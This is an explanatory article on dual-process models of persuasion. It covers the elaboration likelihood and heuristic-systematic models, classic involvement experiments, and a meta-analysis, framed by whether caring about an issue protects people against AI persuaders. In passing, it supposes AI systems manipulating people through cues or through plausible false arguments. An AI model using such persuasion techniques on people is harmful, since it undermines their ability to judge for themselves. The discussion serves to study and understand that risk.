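# Dual-process models of persuasion: does personal involvement protect people, including from AI persuaders?

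## What do the two models say happens when a message persuades?

Dual-process models of persuasion are theories in social psychology about how messages change people's minds. Roughly, they hold that people who care little about an issue judge a message by surface features, such as who sent it, while people who care a lot judge it by its arguments. The answers to two questions about AI systems depend on whether this is right. A persuader has an advantage because it needs to find only one weakness in a person, while the person must guard against all of them. The first question is whether that advantage matters mainly in unimportant decisions. The second is whether an AI system can make people treat an important decision as if it were unimportant.

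Both models date from around 1980, when psychologists had decades of conflicting results on persuasion. For example, some experiments found that experts persuaded better than laymen, others found no difference, and in a few the expert did worse. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, observed that results were similarly inconsistent for nearly every variable studied, and they proposed their elaboration likelihood model to bring order to the field. Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model independently, as a graduate student who doubted that people are as careful as some of the theories on her reading list implied. Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, recount how her parents studied the issues of the Kennedy–Nixon campaign in detail while she, still a child, chose Kennedy because he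 looked better.

In both models, the effect of an expert, a long list of reasons or a cheering crowd depends on how much thinking the audience does.

### Attitudes, arguments and cues

In this literature, an attitude is a general evaluation of an issue, an object, another person or oneself. Persuasion is any change in an attitude that results from exposure to a communication. The change need not be toward the truth, so a person who moves from a correct opinion to a mistaken one after reading a leaflet has still been persuaded.

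Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information in a message that helps the recipient judge the merits of the position it advocates, on whatever dimensions matter to them. A cue is a feature of the situation, such as an attractive speaker, that can shift an attitude without the person weighing the arguments.

Their example is a cigarette advertisement with a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar will look for arguments in the list. A teenage smoker who wants to impress his friends may find the argument in the picture, because he is buying an image. An older non-smoker has no interest in the matter, so the scenery may be a cue that gives her a brief warm feeling. A teenage non-smoker may notice only that there are a lot of reasons. So nobody can sort the contents of a message into arguments and cues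 without knowing who is reading it and what that person wants. Researchers in this field call an argument strong when people who are asked to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, so a strong argument can be false.

Stakes are different from involvement. The stakes are what depends on a decision, whether or not the person notices. Involvement is how much the issue matters to the person, whether because of its outcomes, their values, or the impression their answer will make on other people. A tenant who signs a lease unread has high stakes and low involvement. The models are about involvement. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, expected people to study a message when they *perceive* that an accurate judgement is important, either because the topic matters to them personally or because the opinion they give will have consequences, as a juror's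 does. Under both models, people can misjudge what matters, which is why it is an open question whether they are protected from AI persuaders when they make important decisions.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message and relating it to what one already knows. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold attitudes that are correct by their own standards. They add that the effort people are willing or able to put into this varies a great deal. Suppose the head of the treasury proposes a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults a tax lawyer and reworks her own return under the new rules. Another agrees because he trusts the speaker, or stops listening because he objects to any tax rise. Most people fall somewhere in between, so Petty and Cacioppo describe effort as a continuum. Low effort can be reasonable, because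 people meet far more messages in a day than they could examine.

Where someone lands on the continuum depends on both motivation and ability. Personal relevance and a sense of personal responsibility for the judgement raise motivation. People also differ in need for cognition, a lasting tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe treats this tendency and relevance as the two leading influences on motivation. The usual examples for ability are prior knowledge of the topic, which increases it, and distraction, which reduces it. Experimenters have distracted people with static on a recording or a bank of flashing lights they had to watch.

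People need both motivation and ability to think a message through, and involvement supplies only the motivation. A patient reading about his own treatment may care a great deal about what the page says, but if he cannot follow the language, he may still have to go by the hospital's reputation. Petty and Cacioppo say that people with high motivation and low ability fall back on cues, much as indifferent people do.

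The model describes persuasion as a sequence of steps. If a person both wants to think about a message and can, the next step depends on whether their thoughts are mostly favourable, mostly unfavourable, or neither. If the person then stores those favourable or unfavourable thoughts, or if different reactions now come to mind more readily than before, the attitude changes by what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. The change can go against the speaker, since an attentive audience that hears a poor argument may end up more opposed than it was at the start. If the sequence breaks off at any point, a cue may still change the attitude by the peripheral route. Without a cue, the person keeps the old attitude.

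Petty and Cacioppo compare the routes to two students in an exam. One has studied, relates each question to what she remembers and picks the answer that seems right. The other doesn't know the material and relies on rules about exams, such as that "a" is seldom the correct answer. He may think quite hard, but he is on the peripheral route because he is thinking about test-taking rather than the question. Similarly, someone who works out that a speaker must be honest because he is arguing against his own interest has reasoned without yet considering any of the speaker's arguments. The student who studied can still be wrong, but she is more likely to be right and more likely to give the same answers next week.

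A single variable can play several parts in this process, and which part it plays depends largely on how much thinking is going on. Petty (2020), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a set of lecture slides, uses emotion as the example:

- Emotion can be a cue. Someone who is hardly thinking feels good and concludes that they like the product.
- It can be an argument. Someone who is thinking hard asks whether the feeling is evidence. That a person makes you happy bears on whether to marry them; that an advertisement makes you happy says much less about the thing advertised.
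- It can bias the thinking. In a good mood, pleasant consequences seem more likely, so the same arguments come out looking better.
- It can change the amount of thinking. Sadness may signal a problem that needs solving, and sad people may then look at a message more closely than happy people do. This matters most in the middle of the continuum, where people have not yet decided whether a message deserves their time.

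The credibility of a source can also play all of these roles, which is how the model explains the older, contradictory findings about experts. Later work added a fifth role, which is to affect people's confidence in their own thoughts. Petty describes an experiment that he and Pablo Briñol published in 2003, in which students listened over headphones to a message in favour of compulsory final exams. The experimenters told them to listen carefully and to nod or shake their heads once a second, supposedly to test the headphones. Nodding raised agreement when the arguments were strong and lowered it when they were weak. The proposed explanation is that nodding made people more confident in whatever they were thinking. Petty reports that an expert source also makes people who are thinking hard trust their own thoughts more. If that is right, an expert can influence careful readers without serving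 as a shortcut.

Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective thinking, which reveals the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones, from relatively biased thinking, which favours one conclusion. High personal relevance can lead to either kind. A couple shopping for a first mortgage want the best loan and do not mind which bank provides it, so their thinking is likely to be fairly even-handed, and more of it helps them find the better loan. Parents wondering whether their child is a delinquent also think hard, but one possible answer is threatening, so more thinking may help them find excuses.

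The model's best-remembered postulate is a trade-off. As people's motivation or ability to weigh arguments falls, cues become relatively more important, and as scrutiny rises they become relatively less important. Because this shift is only relative, O'Keefe explains, the model still allows argument quality to influence inattentive people and a speaker's credibility to influence attentive ones.

Under the last postulate, attitudes changed through the central route should last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes changed by a cue. Petty and Cacioppo give several reasons. Someone who evaluates arguments one by one repeatedly draws on what they already know about the subject, which strengthens the links within that knowledge and makes both the attitude and the reasons for it easier to recall. Easier recall makes the attitude more likely to guide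 action and the reasons more readily available when someone challenges it. People may also notice that they have thought a lot about the matter, and so hold the attitude with more confidence.

The comparison assumes that both people saw the same message and changed their attitudes by the same amount. Attitudes formed from cues can also last, but they need reminders, which is one reason brands and candidates repeat their messages. Someone who buys a car or votes for a candidate because of a cue, such as a jingle, then has a reason to pay attention to later information about that choice, and may end up with a well-considered attitude.

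Chaiken tested durability by telephoning her subjects about ten days after they had read a message, in what looked like an unrelated campus survey. Opinion change lasted better when the message's content had produced it than when the speaker's likability had. For resistance, Petty cites work he published with Curtis Haugtvedt in 1992, in which people low and high in need for cognition received a message and then a second one attacking it. The changed attitudes of those high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, held up better. Both results fit the postulate, but ten days is a short time. People who differ in need for cognition may also differ in other ways that affect how easily they change their minds, so the 1992 comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking.

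Durable beliefs can also be false. On this account, a false argument that survives careful thought should leave a belief that is harder to dislodge than one left by a slogan. The model therefore implies that AI persuaders could do more lasting damage through the central route than through cues, although people who worry about them tend to picture manipulation through cues.

### The heuristic-systematic model

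Chaiken's model also describes two ways people handle a message. In systematic processing, they put effort into studying the available information. In heuristic processing, they apply simple learned rules, such as "experts know best" or "if most people agree, it is probably right". For example, someone judging a new economic plan systematically reads as many reports on it as she can find, while someone judging it heuristically finds out what a well-known economist thinks of it and adopts that view.

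In the 1980 version, people choose between heuristic and systematic processing by weighing effort against reliability. Heuristic rules take little effort, but over many uses they lead people to accept some conclusions they would have rejected on inspection and to reject others they would have accepted. Chaiken and her colleagues later replaced this with a more exact account built on two principles. The least effort principle is that people prefer the easier way of reaching a judgement, other things equal. The sufficiency principle is that they keep working until they are as confident as they want to be, a level called the sufficiency threshold. The gap between the confidence people have and the confidence they want drives their effort. They try to close it with heuristics first, and turn to systematic processing only if a gap remains and they have the time and knowledge for it.

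Suppose confidence is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and a woman who has heard a little about the economic plan is at 60. Learning that a credible economist supports it raises her to 70. If the plan hardly concerns her and she would be content with 65, she stops there without reading the argument. If the plan would affect her pension and she wants to be at 90, she is still 20 short and has to read the argument.

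In general, with *C* for present confidence, *h* for what the heuristics add and *T* for the threshold, systematic processing begins when

*C* + *h* < *T*

and the person is able to do it. Involvement enters mainly through *T*. Someone who cares more wants to be surer. But *T* is only one of three quantities, and changes in the others can produce results that a simple contrast between caring and not caring would miss.

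If the woman who would settle for 65 glances at the article and the economist's reasons look surprisingly thin, his name adds only 2 to her confidence. She is then at 62 and has a reason to read on, although the plan is no more important to her than before. Maheswaran and Chaiken found this pattern in 1991: people with an unimportant task studied a message closely only when its content clashed with the cue. The woman with the pension, by contrast, may trust the economist so completely that his support adds 30. She then reaches 90 and stops without studying the argument, even though she has a great deal at stake. She can reach her threshold this way even if her confidence is undeserved. If her threshold is 90 but she has to decide in the next five minutes, she will decide at 70 and may well feel uneasy about it.

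So there are two ways to get someone to give little thought to an important judgement. One is to lower the confidence they want, for instance by making the matter look routine. The other is to raise the confidence they have, which doesn't require convincing them that the decision is unimportant.

People use a heuristic only if they have learned the rule, something in the situation brings it to mind, and they regard it as a fair guide to the judgement in question. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give the example of a voter who likes Greenpeace and the National Basketball Association equally well. On an environmental measure, an endorsement from Greenpeace may add a good deal to her confidence, while one from the basketball league may add nothing. People can apply such rules deliberately or without noticing. Careful people may therefore still use heuristics but become choosier about which ones they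 trust.

The account so far assumes that people want to be right. Chaiken and her colleagues later added two other motives. People with a defence motive want to protect an existing belief or a group they belong to, and people with an impression motive want to express an opinion that will please somebody. Either motive can drive heuristic or systematic processing. The sufficiency principle still applies, except that people now want to be confident that their judgement will serve their motive. A defensive reader remembers that experts know best when an expert agrees with her, but that outsiders can't be trusted when he disagrees. Someone about to meet a stranger whose views he doesn't know may settle on a moderate position because moderate positions cause few arguments. If either motive is strong enough and people have enough time, they will study the message in detail, but selectively. Chaiken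 and Ledgerwood think that these people usually believe they are being open-minded.

Involvement may not make people even-handed, because all three motives are ways of caring about an issue and only the accuracy motive pushes people to weigh the arguments fairly.

The model also describes what happens when someone both uses a heuristic and studies the message, as a careful reader of the economist's article might.

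If the arguments hold up, they support the same conclusion as the economist's reputation, and each can separately increase the reader's agreement. Chaiken calls this additivity.

If the arguments turn out to be poor, what she learned from reading contradicts the cue and can override it, which is called attenuation. Many of the early experiments found that cues had no effect on highly involved people, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood attribute this to attenuation. They think the cues lost their effect because the content contradicted them, and might have kept some effect if the content had agreed with them.

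If the arguments are mixed or ambiguous, the economist's name can lead her to expect good sense in them and so to find it. The model's term for this is bias, and the cue works by influencing her careful thinking. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, reported such an effect among people who believed that their judgement of a new product was important. The reader would find this bias hard to detect in herself, since she really has weighed the arguments and can list her reasons.

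### Where the models agree and differ

The two models share much of this. In both, effort varies along a continuum, people need motivation and ability to study a message, and a person who lacks either tends to rely on something simpler. Both also allow for effortful thinking that is biased. The models overlap enough that Petty's slides cite Chaiken and Maheswaran's 1994 experiment as an example of a source influencing the direction of people's thoughts, which is one of the roles a variable can play in his own model. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) went further, arguing in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that a single process is enough to explain the findings.

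The peripheral route in the elaboration likelihood model is broader than heuristic processing in the heuristic-systematic model. It covers any attitude change that happens without weighing the merits, including simple conditioning, where people come to like a thing because it keeps appearing next to something pleasant. Heuristic processing covers only the use of a learned rule. The heuristic-systematic model also has a stopping rule, which explains why a person who is thinking would stop at a particular point. The seven postulates of the elaboration likelihood model describe what raises or lowers effort but don't specify where it ends.

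The most important disagreement here is over whether the two modes can work at once. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that the elaboration likelihood model treats its routes as mutually exclusive, while their heuristic-systematic model lets the modes occur together and interact. The first claim seems to overstate what Petty and Cacioppo wrote. Their postulate is about the relative importance of the two routes, and O'Keefe, who describes the routes as idealised ends of a continuum, expects a mixture of both processes in the middle. He does identify a real difference, though. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues lose influence as thinking gains it, but in the heuristic-systematic model they need not.

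The two models differ when a highly involved reader gets good arguments from a source she trusts. Under the heuristic-systematic model, the source's reputation should directly increase her agreement beyond what the arguments achieve. Under the elaboration likelihood model, that direct effect should be comparatively small, but the reputation could still influence her in other ways, for instance by biasing her thoughts or making her more confident in them. Neither model, then, supports the popular summary that cues stop working on people who care about an issue. Caring leads people to think more if they are able to, and it weakens a cue most when the content of the message plainly contradicts it. When the content is ambiguous or agrees with the cue, a trusted source can still influence someone who cares a great deal and has read every line.

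## What did experiments find when they raised the personal stakes?

Both models predict that people who care about an issue respond to different things in a message than people who don't. To test this, an experimenter needs two groups that differ only in how much they care. Such groups rarely exist already, because people who care about an issue also tend to know more about it and hold stronger views. If they react differently to a message, the experimenter can't tell whether the cause was their involvement, their knowledge, or the strength of their views.

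Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, credit Robert Apsler and David Sears with a method for varying involvement. In 1968, Apsler and Sears told some students that a proposed change in university rules would take effect while they were still enrolled, and told others that it would take effect after they had graduated. If students are assigned to the two versions at random, the message and the audience stay the same and only the involvement changes. Neither group has anything real at stake, because the experimenters made up the proposal.

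### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, used this method with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students read that the new chancellor was looking for policy changes and had asked several people and groups for statements, and that the psychology department was helping to rate the recordings for broadcast quality. Each student then listened to a recording of a man arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

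The experimenters varied three things:

- **Involvement.** Half the students read that the changes would start the following year, in time to catch them. The other half read that the changes would start in ten years.
- **Source.** Half believed that the recording came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. The others believed that a class at a local high school had written the report.
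- **Arguments.** Half heard eight strong arguments and half heard eight weak ones, in messages of equal length. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had had to take the exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

Afterwards the students rated the exam on several scales, supposedly because their own views might affect how they rated the recording. The experimenters combined these ratings into one score, measured in standard deviations, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view of the exam. Another 18 students gave their opinion of the exam without hearing any message.

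| Involvement | Arguments | Princeton-chaired commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (exam next year) | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High (exam next year) | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low (exam in ten years) | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Low (exam in ten years) | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |
| No message (control group) | None | −0.18 (no source) | |

To get the effect of the source at one level of involvement, average the two scores for the commission and subtract the average of the two for the high-school class. For the students with low involvement this gives

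(0.40 + 0.25)/2 − (−0.12 − 0.64)/2 ≈ 0.71

and for those with high involvement

(0.64 − 0.38)/2 − (0.61 − 0.58)/2 ≈ 0.12.

The same calculation for strong against weak arguments gives about 0.34 under low involvement and 1.11 under high involvement. Moving the exam closer therefore cut the advantage of a distinguished source to about a sixth of its size and more than tripled the advantage of strong arguments. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this trade-off.

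The estimates are rough because each of the eight groups had only about 18 students. The change in the effect of the arguments was fairly clear (p < .02, meaning that a change this large would turn up by chance in fewer than one in fifty experiments if involvement made no difference). The change in the effect of the source only just reached the conventional threshold of .05. The reported test statistics imply a 95% interval of about zero to 1.2 units for the drop in the source effect, and about −0.3 to 0.5 for the effect that remained under high involvement. The results therefore don't show whether the cue stopped working or still worked at reduced strength. The difference matters because the heuristic-systematic model allows a cue to keep some influence on careful readers.

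The experimenters varied the arguments much more than the source, at least as the students saw it, so the table doesn't show that arguments are more powerful than sources in general. The students rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 on an 11-point scale and the weak ones at 4.5. They rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when the source was the commission and 5.7 when it was the high-school class. Even this rating depended more on the arguments than on the named source, since it was 7.6 among students who heard strong arguments and 4.9 among those who heard weak ones. It is more useful to compare the size of each effect under low involvement with its size under high involvement.

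Students who expected to face the exam remembered no more of the arguments than the others. Students who remembered more arguments also did not agree with the message more. Petty and colleagues concluded that involvement had affected how people evaluated the arguments, rather than how many they took in. This is reasonable, but they inferred it from the pattern of attitudes and did not measure the students' thoughts.

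### The same pattern with other messages

Chaiken did collect students' thoughts in the first of two experiments she published in 1980. She told students at the University of Massachusetts that they would come back for an interview and a group discussion on a topic she had assigned them. They then read an interview with a university administrator, either on their own topic or on a different one. The administrator first said how he liked working with undergraduates, describing them as responsible and mature in one version and irresponsible and immature in the other. He then gave either six or two arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to a trimester system.

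Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments changed opinions by about 1.7 points more than two did on a 15-point scale, while the likable administrator changed them by only 0.6 points more than the less likable one. Among the other students, the extra arguments added about 0.8 points and likability added 1.4. The averages follow the same pattern as those in the exam experiment.

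The evidence that the two groups differed is weak, though. Chaiken had usable data from 183 students. When she tested each effect separately in each group, the predicted effects were significant and the others were not, but that can happen even when the groups don't reliably differ. When she tested the difference between the groups directly, she got p = .25 for likability and p = .24 for the number of arguments. Differences at least that large would each appear in about one experiment in four even if involvement didn't change either effect.

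Her other measures support the prediction better. The experimenter secretly timed the students, and those who expected a discussion spent longer on the interview. They also recalled more arguments, an average of 2.40 compared with 1.98 in the other group. The correlation between favourable thoughts about the message and change of opinion was .41 among students who expected a discussion and .20 among the others. Correlations can't establish that the thoughts caused the change, but they are more direct evidence of the process than the attitude scores alone.

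Chaiken's second experiment produced a clearer difference in opinions. Eighty students at the University of Toronto read a speech in favour of a trimester system that would start in either 1981 or 1985. The speaker was either a likable man who gave one argument or an unlikable man who gave five. Students with the later date changed their opinions by 4.68 points for the likable man and 2.18 for the unlikable one. Students with the earlier date changed theirs by 2.78 for the likable man and 3.73 for the unlikable one, although that difference was not significant by itself. The change in pattern between the dates was significant (p < .05). The speaker's manner and the number of arguments varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A long list of arguments can also serve as a cue, so the exam experiment varied the arguments' quality and kept their number at eight.

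Petty and colleagues extended the test to advertising in 1983. They gave 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for a made-up disposable razor called Edge. Students in the high-involvement groups read that they could choose a brand of disposable razor as a gift for taking part, and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The low-involvement groups were offered toothpaste and read that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast.

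The strong advertisement included the claim that Edge had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor in direct tests. The weak one contained the claims that the razor floated in water and had been "designed with the bathroom in mind". The endorsers were either two well-known athletes (a golfer and a tennis player) or ordinary-looking people from Bakersfield, California.

The students rated the razor from −4 to +4. The athletes raised the average rating by about 1.1 points under low involvement, but lowered it by about 0.2 under high involvement, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The advantage of strong arguments over weak ones grew from about 0.9 points under low involvement to about 3.1 under high involvement. Both changes were significant (p < .0001 for the second). The strong arguments had a reliable effect even on the low-involvement students, who were expecting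 toothpaste. The trade-off described in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* allows for such an effect.

A reviewer of the razor paper suggested that the students might not have been able to evaluate both the endorser and the arguments, so those who concentrated on the arguments had no attention left for the athletes. The authors replied that the students had gone through the booklet at their own pace, and that the involved students recognised the athletes and liked them at least as much as the others did. So the involved students had noticed the athletes, but liking them did not make the students like the razor more.

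Among uninvolved students, the athletes improved opinions of the razor but had no significant effect on how likely students said they were to buy it. Stronger arguments did raise that likelihood, and raised it more among involved students. The correlation between liking the razor and intending to buy it was .59 among involved students and .36 among the others. This tentatively supports the claim that considered attitudes guide behaviour better, but the difference between the correlations was not statistically significant, and the study did not observe actual purchases.

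### Involvement can make people easier to persuade

Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues had earlier theorized that involvement makes people harder to persuade. They argued that people who care about an issue reject a wider range of positions on it, so a message is more likely to argue for a position they reject. If that were generally true, involvement would protect people against every kind of persuader.

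Chaiken reports that in an experiment Petty and Cacioppo published in 1979, involvement made a message more persuasive when its arguments were strong and less persuasive when they were weak.

The later experiments had the same pattern. In the exam experiment, averaged over the two sources, high involvement raised agreement with the strong message from 0.14 to about 0.63 and lowered agreement with the weak one from about −0.20 to −0.48. In the razor experiment, it raised the average rating after strong arguments from about 1.4 to 1.9 and lowered it after weak ones from about 0.5 to −1.2. The involved students were more sceptical of the razor overall, as Sherif's theory predicts, but the theory does not explain why their scepticism depended so much on the arguments.

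In the exam experiment, only two of the eight groups were significantly more favourable to the exam than a control group that had heard no message. Students in both groups expected to face the exam and had heard strong arguments for it, so the message most clearly persuaded the people with the most to lose. This comparison is less secure than the others because the experimenters recruited the 18 control students about two years later, after the journal's reviewers had asked for them. A smaller set of control data, collected on one of the same scales at the time of the main experiment, did not differ significantly.

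Involvement did appear to help people resist weak arguments from a respected source. When the commission's arguments were weak, students scored 0.25 if the exam was ten years off and −0.38 if it was a year away. But the experiment is too small for confidence, since the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The evidence for this protection comes from the overall pattern and from the razor experiment, where the weak advertisement with the athletes scored 1.21 under low involvement and −1.36 under high involvement.

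The same razor experiment shows the limit of that protection. Edge did not exist, so it had never beaten a competitor in a test, yet the involved students gave it their highest ratings when the advertisement claimed that it had. They could see that floating in water is a poor reason to choose a razor, but they could not check a false report of a test. Close attention helps people notice bad reasons, but it protects them much less against invented facts that would be good reasons if they were true.

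### When involved people still use cues

Some results in these experiments suggest that cues can still influence people who care. In Chaiken's first experiment, the administrator's likability made no significant difference to involved students on average, but its effect seemed to depend on how many arguments he gave. With six arguments, the unlikable version was slightly more persuasive, producing 3.28 points of opinion change against 2.79. With only two, the likable version was much more persuasive, at 2.20 against 0.48. This pattern was only marginally significant (p < .10), so it may be due to chance.

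In her second experiment, Chaiken asked students how far they typically agreed with people they liked. She expected less involved students to report more agreement, but among those who got a single argument from the likable man, the highly involved students reported more. She suggested that they wanted to judge the content but found one argument too little to go on, so they turned to the speaker. She also cited a 1969 review by James McCroskey, which found that a speaker's credibility mattered only when the message contained little evidence.

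This fits the sufficiency principle well. If a reader is still less sure than she wants to be after reading the whole message, the speaker's reputation may be all she has left to go on, so caring more could make her rely more on that cue.

Before the razor experiment, Petty and Cacioppo ran into a different problem in a study that varied how attractive the endorsers in a shampoo advertisement were. They expected attractiveness to matter less to people who could soon buy the product, but it mattered equally at both levels of involvement. They thought the endorsers' looks, especially their hair, might have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. That explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after their prediction had failed. For the razor experiment, they sensibly checked beforehand that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor.

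### How much did the students care?

"High involvement" in these experiments means higher than in the other group, and the level was often modest. In the exam experiment, students given a start date of next year rated the chance that the exam would arrive during their studies at 5.5 on an 11-point scale, below the midpoint, while those given a date ten years away rated it at 2.7. The ratings covered only likelihood, so we can't tell how much the students would have minded the exam.

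In Chaiken's first experiment, raising the stakes changed how much students wanted to be well informed about the topic by less than one point on a 15-point scale. In the razor experiment, the involved students remembered which gift they had been promised, but it was a disposable razor, so they had little at stake.

Even these small differences in involvement had visible effects, which is encouraging for both models. People choosing a cancer treatment or a mortgage may well be more careful still, but they may also be frightened, tired or committed to a particular answer, and none of these experiments tested those conditions. In the razor experiment, the advertisements were simple and the students had as long as they liked, so nearly all of them could weigh the arguments if they wanted to. The experiment therefore provides evidence about motivation, but little about people who care a great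 deal and can't follow the argument.

The experiments also induced different kinds of involvement. An exam requirement would affect a student's own life, whereas expecting a discussion next week may mainly make a student want to express a defensible view. In a later meta-analysis, Johnson and Eagly argued that researchers had used "involvement" for three things that should be distinguished. Chaiken found broadly similar patterns when students expected a discussion and when they expected a change to the university calendar, but her two experiments were too small to establish that both kinds of involvement have the same effect.

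### Close attention to an unimportant message

Maheswaran and Chaiken found in two 1991 experiments that low involvement does not always mean little thought. They gave people a persuasive message and a cue, which was information about what other people thought. The cue either matched the message's content or clashed with it. In the first experiment, some people believed their task was important and others believed it was unimportant.

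People with an important task studied the message closely whether or not it matched the consensus. Those with an unimportant task did so only when it clashed with the consensus, and otherwise relied mainly on the consensus. In the second experiment, everyone believed the task was unimportant, so its importance could not explain any extra effort. In both experiments, attitudes generally varied with how closely people studied the message, and they supported the model's claims about additivity and attenuation.

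According to the heuristic-systematic model, the clash made these readers less confident without making them care more. Even an indifferent audience therefore has some defence against a persuader whose message is plainly worse than their reputation suggests.

That defence depends on the kind of surprise. Petty, Fleming and colleagues contrast the 1991 result with research in which a source took an unexpected position and the surprise *reduced* the attention people gave to the message. This is possibly because someone who argues against their apparent interests seems honest, so people feel less need to check their arguments. An indifferent reader also has no clash to notice when the cue and the content agree, as they would if a trusted source gave a plausible but false argument.

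## When does caring about an issue fail to protect people?

The students who faced an exam or chose a razor had something practical to gain or lose. In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) examined whether people respond differently to a message when they care about the issue for other reasons.

### Three kinds of involvement

Johnson and Eagly define involvement as the motivation that arises when an attitude connects with part of how a person sees themselves.

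Value-relevant involvement arises when an issue relates to a person's lasting values, as abortion does for many people. Sherif and his colleagues had this kind in mind when they predicted that involved people would be hard to persuade. Outcome-relevant involvement arises when an issue relates to something the person hopes to get fairly soon, mainly by their own efforts. The exam experiment and others like it induced this kind. Impression-relevant involvement is concern about how an answer will look to other people. Philip Zimbardo induced it in 1960 by telling people that their opinion would reveal a great deal about them, and Johnson and Eagly used the same label for Chaiken's students who expected an interview and a discussion.

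They expected each kind of involvement to affect persuasion differently. People whose values are at issue should resist a message that opposes them. People with an outcome at issue should want to know whether the arguments are any good, so they should agree more with strong arguments and less with weak ones. People who expect an audience, and don't know what that audience thinks, should stay near a moderate position whether the arguments are strong or weak.

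Real issues don't always fit neatly into one kind of involvement. In an experiment Rhine and Severance published in 1970, the involving issue was a tuition increase at the University of California. Their subjects were students there, so the issue looks outcome-relevant. Johnson and Eagly counted it as value-relevant because it was a public controversy and students had marched on the state capitol over it, though they admit the case is not clear-cut.

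### What 38 studies found

Johnson and Eagly searched databases and reference lists for studies that gave people a message with supporting arguments and then compared how much the more involved and the less involved people agreed with it. They left out studies that obviously mixed involvement up with something else, including much of Sherif's early work. That left 38 studies, 34 of them on college students. Two studies varied two kinds of involvement, so there were 40 comparisons.

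For each comparison they calculated an effect size, corrected for small samples:

*d* = (average persuasion of the more involved − average persuasion of the less involved) / standard deviation

A positive *d* means the involved people were more persuaded. The averages give more weight to more precise studies. Johnson and Eagly also had 182 students rate the studies' arguments on a 15-point scale, which let them sort most of the messages into strong and weak. The brackets below give 95% intervals.

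| Kind of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 (−0.57 to −0.40) | −0.28 (−0.42 to −0.14) | −0.58 (−0.71 to −0.45) |
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.43) | −0.26 (−0.39 to −0.14) |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 (−0.33 to −0.01) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.02) | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.11) |

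Outcome-relevant involvement had no overall effect because it made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, as both dual-process models predict. Value-relevant involvement made people harder to persuade with either kind of argument, though less so with strong ones. If persuasion scores follow a normal distribution, its overall effect of −0.48 means that the average highly involved person was less persuaded than about two-thirds of the less involved people.

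With strong arguments, value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement had opposite effects. The comparison between the two is safest for these arguments, because the student raters scored them similarly in the value-relevant studies (9.1) and the outcome-relevant studies (9.4). The raters judged the weak arguments to be stronger in the value-relevant studies (7.9) than in the outcome-relevant ones (6.9).

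People who care about an issue because of their values have some protection against bad arguments that oppose their view, but they are also less likely to accept a good argument when their view is mistaken.

The findings on impression-relevant involvement are much less certain, since they come from only five studies. In one of them, Chaiken's first experiment, involved students responded more to extra arguments than the others did, contrary to what Johnson and Eagly's account would suggest. But the difference was well within what chance could produce, so it is weak evidence either way. Opinions that people adjust for an audience may also be temporary. Johnson and Eagly cite experiments in which people moderated their views before an expected discussion, then returned roughly to their original views when the experimenter cancelled it.

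### Did the results depend on who ran the study?

Johnson and Eagly noticed that some researchers found the expected pattern for outcome-relevant involvement much more strongly than others. They grouped the studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues with one by Michael Leippe and Roger Elkin, because Leippe had also taken his doctorate at Ohio State University in the late 1970s. In this Ohio State group, involvement increased persuasion by strong arguments (*d* = 0.56) and reduced persuasion by weak ones (*d* = −0.58). Among other researchers, the effects were 0.14 and 0.01, and neither differed reliably from zero.

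Subtracting the second figure from the first shows roughly how much more argument quality mattered to involved people than to uninvolved people. The difference is 1.14 standard deviations for the Ohio State group and 0.13 for everybody else. These figures are rough because not every study used both strong and weak arguments. Still, the gap between the groups is very large, and it concerns the most important finding here, that people with something to lose see through weak arguments.

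Johnson and Eagly could not explain the gap. It did not seem to come from a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments in the Ohio State studies, because the student raters saw no such difference. The Ohio State researchers may have been better at making students feel involved, but this is hard to check because 40% of the outcome-relevant studies had no suitable measure of whether the manipulation had worked. Johnson and Eagly raise the possibility, without claiming to have evidence for it, that the Ohio State researchers were also less willing to publish weak results than researchers with no theory to defend.

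The studies also covered a narrow range of topics. Sixteen of the 20 outcome-relevant studies used college issues, and 11 of those used a proposal for comprehensive exams. In 15 of the 20, the students knew little or nothing about the topic beforehand. Johnson and Eagly suspect that outcome-relevant involvement may mainly affect people who are forming an attitude rather than changing one they already have. If they are right, the classic experiments apply more to someone choosing a first pension plan than to someone reconsidering a religion or a political party.

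### One kind of involvement with biased thinking?

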